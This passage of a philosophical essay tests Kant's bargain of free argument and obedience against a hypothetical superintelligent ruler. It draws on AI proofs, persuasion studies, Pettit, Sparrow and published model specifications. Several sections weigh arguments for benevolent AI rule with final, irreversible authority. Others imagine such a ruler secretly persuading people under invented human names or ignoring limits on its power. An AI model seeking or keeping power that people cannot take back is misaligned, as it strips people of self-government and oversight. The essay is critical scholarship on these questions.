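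He adds "a machine that proves for me" to Kant's book, adviser and doctor. He thinks the trouble begins when mathematicians accept a result that nobody could understand in a lifetime. They would then hold it on authority, much as medieval believers held truths that reached them through a clergy in a language they could not read. He does not object to the 1976 proof of the four-colour theorem, in which a computer checked nearly two thousand cases, because people had devised the strategy and could explain it.

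Gamburd answers the objection that mathematicians already rely on results they have not checked. He compares such a result to a promissory note, because the proof exists and anyone with the training can ask to see it. He admits that OpenAI's proof had not been read but could be, so it was a warning of what he fears rather than an example of it.

Since he wrote, mathematicians have learned more about the proof but little about why the result is true. NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) reported on 22 September that mathematicians believed the proof was technically correct but were struggling to get any understanding from it. On 6 October a team led by Anders Hansen of Cambridge published *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (2026), which showed that the Lean code does not faithfully translate the written paper. For example, one lemma is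 stronger in the written paper than in the code. A successful check of the code therefore does not guarantee that the 166-page paper is correct.

The mismatch probably doesn't invalidate the result. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026), Hansen thinks the code contains a different solution from the paper's, and OpenAI accepts that its models may have found two proofs. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million-dollar prize for solving the problem, said in September that it had "apparently been settled". Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations* explains that the institute will consider a solution only after it has been in print for two years and mathematicians generally accept it, and OpenAI has said it does not intend to claim the prize.

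In a more extreme case, on 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem about prime numbers. He had found it with Anthropic's model Claude. Alpöge chose the approach, and Claude supplied key steps. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean. The next day, two organisations that maintain Lean and its library certified the statement and the proof, but no person had read the whole argument. Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* (2026) quotes Alpöge's admission that his summary of Claude's parts "might make zero sense".

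Gamburd's comparison with a clergy seems too strong for these two cases, because anyone with a computer can run the checker on public code and learn the verdict without trusting a priest or a company. But Gamburd is right that most people would learn only the verdict. With a political decision they would not get even that, because no program can check whether a pension reform is fair.

A third result shows that readers can still examine and dispute an AI's proof. In October OpenAI announced a proof that Yang–Mills theory, part of the physics of subatomic particles, has a sound mathematical basis. It kept the 1,147-page written argument private while five outside physicists examined the work. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that they approved the result on 10 November and released the code, but said "we do not claim to fully understand"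 the written proof. The mathematician Peter Woit objected in a blog post, *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, that OpenAI had proved a weak kind of existence that the official statement of the problem expressly excludes.

Whether or not Woit is right, he made his case without the secret pages, by comparing what the company had announced with what the problem required. The subjects of a superintelligence could often do the same, checking whether a decision does what the ruler claims without following the ruler's reasoning. This would preserve some public criticism, though it would be limited to results.

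### What a good adviser could add

The case for AI in public reasoning begins with the fact that people often reason poorly together without it. In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, Michael Henry Tessler, Michiel Bakker and colleagues (2024) built the Habermas Machine, named after the German philosopher. Each member of a small group wrote an opinion on a political question. The machine drafted statements that it predicted the whole group would endorse, the members ranked and criticised them, and the machine revised the top-ranked statement.

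More than five thousand people in Britain took part in these experiments. They preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and groups were less divided after the process than before. The revised statements also incorporated criticisms from the minority. The participants wrote their own views before the machine wrote anything and could reject its drafts, so it did not do their thinking for them in Kant's sense. But it did choose the wording they agreed on, and a ruler who drafted every compromise would have a great deal of quiet influence over what people settled for.

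Lisa Argyle and colleagues (2023) gave the AI a smaller part. In *Leveraging AI for Democratic Discourse*, they paired people who disagreed about gun control in an online chat, where an AI suggested more considerate ways of phrasing their messages and users decided whether to accept them. The suggestions improved their partners' opinion of the conversation without measurably changing anyone's view of gun control.

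An AI that takes a side can also do good. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024), people who believed a conspiracy theory discussed their evidence for it with an AI. Their belief fell by about a fifth and had not recovered two months later, a more durable result than Hackenburg's. A person who gives up a false belief because someone has answered his evidence arguably becomes more enlightened. But Costello and other colleagues reported in 2026 that such models can persuade people to adopt conspiracy theories, so the benefit depends on what the AI's controller wants.

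The economist Filipe Campante argues in *AI being great at math makes human mathematicians more valuable, not less* that AI will make human experts more valuable because people will need someone to work out and explain what it has done. He draws on an experiment in which he and his colleagues asked readers of a German newspaper to tell real photographs from AI-generated ones. Afterward, the readers trusted every news source less, including that newspaper, but visited its site more and were more likely to keep subscribing. A newspaper experiment gives only limited support for predictions about a superintelligence. And if the public merely takes the experts' word, it will have replaced one guardian with several, though they can at least contradict each other in print.

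### Rules for a ruler that joins the debate

A good rule would let the ruler publish its reasons to everyone in the same words and under its own name, as Kant's scholar does, but not argue for its policies in private conversation. If it gave each subject a different argument, neighbours who compared notes would have no common text to examine, and contradictions between what it told different people might never be noticed. Keeping the ruler out of public debate altogether would be simpler but worse, because the ruler would then never give its subjects the reasons that Kant thought they needed.

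Under this rule, the ruler might have to let a false rumour about a vaccine spread even when one conversation with each believer could have stopped it. It could publish a correction, but corrections often go unread. Kant would probably have accepted this harm, since he expected people to make some mistakes while learning to think for themselves.

A second rule would require the ruler to disclose its part in any discussion. This rule is easier to defend but protects people less than it seems to. Hackenburg and colleagues note that researchers have not so far found that labelling messages as AI-generated makes them less persuasive. Disclosure would still let researchers measure how much of a debate the ruler had written, and let readers look for the same argument from an independent source.

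Limits on speed and length have better experimental support, since they removed the AI's advantage over the coached debaters. But the restricted AI still argued as well as some of the best debaters in the world, and a superintelligence could hold a billion conversations at once. So a limit would have to cover the total amount the ruler says, not just the length of each message.

People would want to consult AI advisers about the ruler's decisions. Whoever controls an adviser can decide which positions it will argue for, so the ruler should not control all the advisers. The Turkish experiment suggests that an adviser should ask for the user's own view first and give hints before answers. It should also make the best case for any side when asked, including the case against the ruler.

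Gamburd proposes that nothing should count as mathematics until a human being has understood it and can show the next person why it is true. A similar rule for government would prevent any lasting law from taking effect until people who did not work for the ruler could explain and defend it. Emergency measures could take effect without such an explanation if they expired after a fixed time. People would give up some good policies that nobody could explain, but they would never have to live permanently under a law they had to take on trust.

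Gamburd thinks mathematicians can enforce their rule because the AI companies compete with each other and want mathematicians to recognise their results. A superintelligence that held every final decision would have no competitors and would not need its subjects' recognition. It could also break the rules unnoticed, for example by publishing under invented human names. Uhden could protest when the censor withdrew his approval in 1783 because he knew about it, but a reader whom the ruler had secretly persuaded would not know there was anything to protest.

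## The case that the bargain is kept and the case that it is betrayed

A defender of the superintelligent ruler can begin with Kant's 1784 claim that for enlightenment "nothing is required but freedom", by which he meant only the freedom to make public use of one's reason. He did not ask for a vote or a right to dismiss the king. He added that people work their way out of barbarism "of their own accord" as long as nobody deliberately keeps them in it. A superintelligence that censored nothing would give people the one thing he asked for, and it would have no reason to keep anyone ignorant.

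This defence is sound as far as it goes, but Kant was describing what a people needs to become enlightened. He had other requirements for a legitimate arrangement, including that a law must be one the people could have imposed on itself and that one generation may not bind later ones. A ruler could meet his requirement for enlightenment and still break one of these.

### What a secure ruler could offer

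Frederick's tolerance had limits that a stronger ruler would not need. His rescript of 1784 forbade private persons to judge his laws, but a superintelligence could let them judge its laws and publish the records they needed to do it well. It could also protect an unpopular writer from his neighbours, whereas Frederick failed to protect Rousseau from his. Kant thought Frederick's example showed other governments that "in freedom there is not the least cause for anxiety" about public concord, and this would be literally true for a ruler that nobody could threaten.

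Bo Fang's *Kant on the Despotic Danger of a World State* gives two reasons to doubt that such a ruler would keep its people free. Fang argues that Kant rejected a world state in practice because it would be more likely than separate states to become despotic. Its business would be too remote from people's lives for them to stay interested in public discussion. Its ruler would also lose the incentive to preserve freedom, having no rivals and no wars to prepare for.

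The point about incentives matters less for a superintelligence that wants people to do well, since it would need no other reason to leave them free. But their freedom would rest entirely on its good will, as the freedom of Kant's contemporaries rested on Frederick's. The point about interest is harder to answer. A ruler could make its plans more relevant to people by publishing them street by street, but people would still know that nothing they wrote could bind it. Turnout in Hong Kong nearly halved once Beijing vetted the candidates, which suggests that people stop taking part when they cannot change the result.

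### Obedience and disaster

In 1793 Kant defended obedience partly by arguing that somebody must have the last word, since neither the ruler nor the people can judge their own case. He also feared the aftermath of a successful revolt, writing that a people that has destroyed its constitution cannot act as one body, so it splits into factions that try to force new constitutions on each other.

Modern weapons make this argument more urgent. Nick Bostrom calls a world order with one decision-making agency at the top a "singleton". Such an agency could prevent any threat to its supremacy and control the main features of its territory, including taxation. It could be a democratic world government or a superintelligence, and it could stop wars and arms races that separate states cannot. If everyone obeyed it, nobody could start a nuclear war or release an engineered plague.

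But Kant's argument is a problem for the ruler too, because the ruler would judge its own case whenever it disagreed with its subjects. Kant accepted this in a king, but if one ruler made decisions for the whole world, people could not escape its mistakes by moving to another country, or even notice them by comparing their country with another. And the danger of plague justifies a final authority over plague, but it does not explain why the same authority should have the last word on schools or marriages.

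A defender could also say that Kant's subjects never had any power to make the king yield. By Kant's test, a superintelligence that overrode a large majority would wrong no one, as long as a people could have agreed to the law it imposed. This seems right about any particular law, but it leaves open whether subjects should remain without that power forever.

### What obedience was for

Robert Taylor (2012), in *The Progress of Absolutism in Kant's Essay "What Is Enlightenment?"*, argues that Kant meant the bargain to be temporary. He reads the "hard shell" in the last sentence of Kant's essay as absolute monarchy backed by an army. In his account, as people become more enlightened, the formulas their guardians gave them come to seem hollow, and they begin to question any authority that does not have to answer to public reasoning. This questioning eventually brings absolute monarchy to an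 end. Obedience has by then served its purpose, and people who have learned to think for themselves go on to govern themselves.

Taylor finds a parallel in Kant's *Religion* of 1793, where Kant compares the traditions of a church to the membranes around an embryo, which must come off before the child can be born. He also compares them to leading-strings, which help a small child to walk but become a fetter in adolescence.

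Kant says that the people become "capable of freedom in acting", so even on a cautious reading they should end up deciding more for themselves. A ruler that keeps every decision forever prevents that, however much it lets them write. Kant's metaphor about seeds doesn't prove that he expected kings to step down. He never says so in the essay, though it would have been rash to.

Taylor argues that an absolute monarch would let his subjects displace him out of self-interest. In an earlier article, he argued that each stage of a transition to democracy could benefit the monarch in the short run. A superintelligence would have no such interest, because it would not need its subjects' taxes or soldiers. It might still hand over power on principle, but Kant's theory describes nothing that would push it to do so.

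A defender can reply that Kant set no date, that perhaps people will be ready in three hundred years, and that the superintelligence will judge the moment better than they can. One answer is Kant's footnote against clever men who say a people is not yet ripe for freedom. Another is the 1784 essay's rule that a provisional order may last only "for a determinate short time". So a ruler that says "not yet" should be able to say what it is waiting for, and should hand over some things in the meantime. If it did neither, its subjects could not tell whether it was postponing their freedom or refusing it.

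The case for betrayal is stronger still if it starts with the people who put the superintelligence in power. Suppose nine in ten voters choose in a fair referendum to give it the final say on everything. They are in much the same position as Kant's synod, whose contract for "an unceasing guardianship" he called "absolutely null and void". Kant wrote that later generations are "perfectly authorized to reject such decisions", but these voters' great-grandchildren would have no means of doing so.

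One objection is that Kant was writing about a creed nobody may doubt, whereas these great-grandchildren could doubt whatever they liked. Kant left it open whether his rule covers their case. Another is that every generation does things its successors cannot undo, such as driving a species to extinction. But those successors can still decide what to do next, and the referendum would take that power away from them in every field at once. The loss of that power is probably the best argument that the bargain is betrayed, because it would hold even if the superintelligence were perfectly kind and never silenced anyone.

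### The good father and the kind master

Kant's 1793 attack on paternal government, which he contrasted with patriotic government, also concerns a benevolent ruler. According to the Kant Lexicon's *Despotism*, the despot treats the country as his property and the citizens as children, while the patriotic sovereign treats them as independent people who can determine their happiness for themselves. Kant thought that a sovereign who tries to make people happy in his own way becomes a despot, and that people who insist on seeking happiness in their own way become rebels.

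On Kant's account, a government is paternal if it decides how people ought to be happy. It can do this even while listening to them, as a good father asks his children what they would like but still makes the decision. A superintelligence that chose people's careers would therefore be paternal even if it consulted them regularly. If it only stopped them from harming one another, it would not be paternal, even if nobody could remove it.

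A defender might say that a superintelligence would know what each person means by happiness and give them that, so it would not impose anyone else's idea of it. But Kant's principle is that each person may seek happiness in whatever way he sees fit, and someone who is given happiness by order is not seeking it. If he changes his mind about what he wants, the change also has no effect until the ruler notices.

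The contemporary philosopher Philip Pettit objects to a ruler's power even when the ruler never uses it. He defines freedom as the absence of domination. One party dominates another to the extent that it can interfere arbitrarily in choices the other is in a position to make. Interference is arbitrary if the person affected has no control over it. Pettit's example is a horse whose rider gives it free rein. The horse goes where it likes, but only because the rider allows it.

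Robert Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, applies this to a superintelligence that is fond of people. His title is a reply to a remark by Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, that if we are lucky, computers "might decide to keep us as pets". Sparrow says that the pets of kind owners are still pets. He argues that a ruler that asks people what they want and listens to their deliberations, but cannot be made to yield, meets only half of what republican freedom requires. Power must be "hostage to reason", which means that a government must justify itself in terms its citizens accept, and that they can check it if they are not convinced, ultimately by overthrowing it.

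Sparrow thinks that even a guarantee that the machine would never want to harm people would not help, because it still could if it wanted to. He also expects domination to affect how people behave. They would try to please the ruler and find it hard to make plans without worrying how it would react. These effects seem more likely under a moody ruler than a reliable one, but his general point does not depend on them.

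In reply, Morgan Luck (2024), in *Freedom, AI and God*, points out that every step of Sparrow's argument would also apply to a perfectly good God. Anyone who accepts the argument should therefore hope that God does not exist, which many people would find hard to believe. Luck then imagines humanity growing decadent and deciding to destroy every alien civilisation that might threaten its comforts. The aliens die if humanity's superintelligence cannot act against human interests, but if it can, it stops the attack. Luck thinks the second future is plainly better, although a machine dominates people in it. He concludes that people should want to be "optimally free", meaning as free as they can be while something exists that would interfere only when that was right.

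Luck's example shows that people might reasonably want something able to stop them from committing an atrocity. It does not support a ruler with final authority over everything, because the attack on the aliens would harm others, and even Kant allowed coercion to prevent that. Luck also compares domination by a good ruler with parenting, though he does not claim that adults are like children. The comparison helps the other side more, because parents are supposed to give up their control eventually. Luck is not confident that a friendly superintelligence would be the right kind of dominator.

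By Pettit's standard, Frederick's subjects were dominated too, even under the original bargain, because they had no control over his power to interfere with them. Kant denied any right to coerce a head of state, so he would have left them dominated. Anyone who accepts Pettit's account of freedom therefore has a reason to reject the bargain under any ruler. An argument that a superintelligence betrays the bargain has to rely instead on what Kant hoped obedience would lead to.

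### Hughes and his critic

James Hughes and a critic in The New Atlantis, a journal about technology and society, argued over much the same question after Hughes published an essay in January 2010. Hughes is a transhumanist, meaning that he favours using technology to take human beings beyond their biological limits. Hughes (2010), in *Problems of Transhumanism*, wrote that the Enlightenment was always divided between liberal democracy and enlightened despotism, and that transhumanists had inherited the division. He cites surveys from 2005 and 2007 in which a third of the members of the World Transhumanist Association would not affirm that multi-party democracy with civil liberties was the best existing system. Frederick II is one of his enlightened despots. (He credits Frederick with abolishing serfdom, which Prussia did only after its defeat by Napoleon.)

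Hughes mainly criticizes coherent extrapolated volition, which the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed in 2004. Under this proposal, a superintelligence would work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wished to be, and would then steer the world towards it. When asked what happens if someone disagrees with the result, Yudkowsky replied that it would be silly to argue with your own extrapolated will. Hughes compares this to the communist claim that workers suffer from false consciousness and that only the Party knows their true interests. Another transhumanist, Michael Anissimov, had argued that power corrupts people because of how they evolved, so a machine built without selfish motives could be trusted with power.

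Like Kant's test, this is based on a hypothetical agreement. But Kant asked only whether a people could agree to a law, which rules out some laws and leaves the rest to politics. Yudkowsky's machine would find out what people would choose and then do it, so people would have nothing left to settle through politics.

Hughes prefers democracy. He expects better brains, helpful AI and electronic communication to make ordinary citizens better able to know and pursue their own interests. Near the end he admits that recent failures of democracy had tested his faith, and writes that he "also would be tempted" by a machine's enlightened despotism if he could convince himself that it was the only way forward.

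In his reply in The New Atlantis, Charles Rubin gave that sentence a lot of weight and suggested that Hughes was almost yearning to be convinced. A reader complained in the comments that Rubin had mined the essay for quotations. Adam Keiper, one of Rubin's colleagues, answered that people expect to find an author's deeply felt conclusions in the last paragraph. The reader had the stronger argument, because Hughes's sentence depends on a condition he does not think anyone has met, and two sentences later he tells transhumanists to work through liberal democracy.

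Rubin's argument about history is much better. He says that liberal thinkers living under despots had to address whoever had the power to reform, so praising a good despot over a bad one did not make them friends of despotism. Despots who introduced liberal reforms also weakened their own hold on power. A superintelligence would not, because its rule would be universal and permanent by design. Prussia fits Rubin's account a little less well than he suggests, since it took a lost war and a revolution to get even a constitution. But he has identified the most important difference between the two kinds of ruler, since Kant could praise a despot partly because he expected the despotism to change.

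Rubin also quotes Alexis de Tocqueville, the French observer of American democracy, who foresaw a mild and far-seeing power that looks after people's pleasures and manages their affairs. Tocqueville wrote that it would resemble a father's power if its aim were to prepare men for manhood, but it seeks to keep them in childhood. Such a power need not silence anyone, so people could have complete freedom of the pen and still live under it.

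### What the AI companies say they want

The companies that build the most capable systems publish documents describing how their models should behave. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) tells the company's models to follow a "clearly defined chain of command". *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains that benefiting humanity is OpenAI's own aim, "not a goal we want our models to pursue autonomously". Models should follow instructions from OpenAI, developers and users, even when some people would disagree with the result in a particular case. OpenAI's stated reason is that it values "human autonomy and intellectual freedom".

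This is almost the reverse of Frederick's maxim, since the machine obeys and the people decide. It clearly rules out a model that takes charge on its own initiative because it thinks people would be better off.

Anthropic released a constitution for its model Claude on 21 January 2026. According to Lawfare, it is in many ways modelled on a traditional constitution and sets out high-level values. Anthropic wants Claude to behave safely and to be "a good, wise, and virtuous agent" that can use judgement when people disagree about morality. So Anthropic relies more openly on the model's character. A good character would not give a model, or a person, the right to rule.

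Making an AI system obey a chain of command or giving it a good character doesn't settle whether people should ever give it power that they cannot take back. The people at the top of the chain could order a model to govern, and the model would be obeying them when it took over. Kant's rule against binding later generations applies to those people more than to the model.

### A banned treatment

Suppose a new treatment ends chronic pain for most patients but kills one in 200. The superintelligent ruler bans it. After a year of free debate, 80% of people want the ban lifted. Whether the ruler should lift the ban depends on what it owes them.

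If the people have only freedom of speech, patients can publish their stories and statisticians can argue over the death rate, but the ban stays if the ruler reads all of it and is not persuaded. The ban may not be unjust on Kant's test, since a people could conceivably agree to it. But the risk falls only on patients who choose to accept it, so the ruler is deciding how much pain a person should bear to avoid a small chance of death. That makes the ban paternal, and it would be just as paternal if 80% of the people supported it.

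Suppose next that the ruler has a duty to answer with reasons, within a month and in terms that the objectors can check. The ruler might show that a second wave of deaths begins in the fifth year, in which case many of the 80% would probably change their minds. Or it might admit that nobody disputes the figures and that it simply gives more weight to the deaths than patients do. People would then know that they disagreed with the ruler about how to live, a question on which it has no special standing, and that the ban would continue anyway.

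A duty to yield to a lasting majority would end it. One poll after a year of excitement is not much evidence of a settled view, so the rule might require two votes, two years apart, with at least 60% in favour each time. Patients would stay in pain while they waited, and some would die because the ban was lifted. If the public came to regret lifting it, they could vote it back. The rule would let people learn from their mistakes, as Kant expected them to learn to walk after a few falls.

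But if the treatment helped only people with a rare disease, they might never persuade 60% of the public to care, and the ban would be just as paternal. A majority might also want to silence somebody. Taylor thinks Kant distrusted republics because half-enlightened citizens would censor ideas that offended them. A ruler with a duty to yield to the majority would need an exception to protect the freedom to publish.

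Under the last settlement, the ruler's authority lapses every ten years unless people renew it. This comes closest to Kant's order for a determinate time, but it might do little for the patients. Most of the 80% would probably renew a ruler that had kept the peace and filled the hospitals with good doctors, and the ban would be renewed along with everything else. It would help to hold separate votes on fields such as medicine and taxation, and to keep people in practice at running them. If no human had run a hospital for fifty years, voting the ruler out would lead to chaos, so a large majority for the ruler would prove very little.

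The table compares the four settlements with the five conditions drawn from Kant's writings, on the assumption that the ruler cannot evade its duties.

| Condition | Speech only | Duty to answer with reasons | Duty to yield to a lasting majority | Authority lapses unless renewed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discussion is unrestricted | Yes | Yes | Yes, if majorities cannot censor | Yes |
| Obedience goes no further than common purposes need | No | No, but the excess is easier to see | Only where most people object | Only if people can withdraw single fields |
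| Nothing is fixed forever | Unclear: people may doubt the ruler but not replace it | Unclear, for the same reason | Laws can change; the ruler stays | Yes |
| Discussion can change government | Only if the ruler is persuaded | Only if the ruler is persuaded | Yes | Yes, but slowly |
| People become able to act freely | No | Slightly | Yes, on questions they vote on | Yes, if they keep practising |

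That assumption matters most for the last two settlements. If the superintelligence could cancel the vote whenever it liked, people would be relying on its good will again, and Pettit would say they were still the horse with a free rein. The duties would be real only if something outside the ruler could enforce them, or if its designers had somehow made it unable to break them. Either way, it would no longer have the final say on everything. A superintelligence that kept the final say could offer people speech and reasons, but not the other two settlements.

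### Reserving only the worst

A compromise would leave nearly everything to people and let the superintelligence make decisions only about threats that could destroy everyone, such as nuclear war, engineered plagues or a rival superintelligence. Kant gives this some support, since he let the head of state judge what the commonwealth needs to survive, and said that the purpose was to keep it in existence, not to make people happy against their will. Bostrom noted that a singleton could contain a great variety of independent groups. Luck's optimal freedom also fits this ruler better than one that decides everything.

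The pain treatment would then be none of the ruler's business, and an 80% majority would be more than enough to allow it. If the treatment used a live virus that could spread from patient to patient and mutate, the ruler could forbid it, and the majority would have to obey.

It is hard to decide which matters threaten everyone, since almost any research might lead to a weapon and almost any quarrel might lead to a war. Kant extended the argument from survival even to trade. He thought a ruler might restrict imports, because a poor people would be too weak to resist its enemies. If the superintelligence decides what counts as a threat to everyone, it can take back any decision it likes by calling it dangerous. A published list of reserved matters would help, especially if anything the ruler added expired after a year unless people approved it. An honest ruler could easily accept such a list,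 but the ruler would still be the stronger party and could ignore the list if it were dishonest.

The compromise also conflicts with unlimited discussion. Someone could endanger everyone by publishing workable instructions for causing a plague, and the ruler would have to either allow it or censor it. A reserved power to prevent catastrophe would be pointless if it did not cover this case. Klein's article of 1784, unlike Kant's essay, left room for exceptions of this kind, and Klein seems to have been right about this. The exception should cover the instructions but never the debate over whether the ruler ought to be able to suppress them.

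It is less clear whether people should be able to abolish the reserved power. A frightened or careless majority could remove the protection just before it was needed. But if the power could never be abolished, one generation would bind all later ones, which Kant said it may not do. His reason was that later generations must be able to correct mistakes and make progress. Since they could do neither if everyone were dead, there is a reasonable argument for making the power hard to remove, perhaps by requiring several large majorities over twenty years. This does not justify making removal impossible, because the ruler's idea of a catastrophe might itself be the mistake that later generations need to correct.
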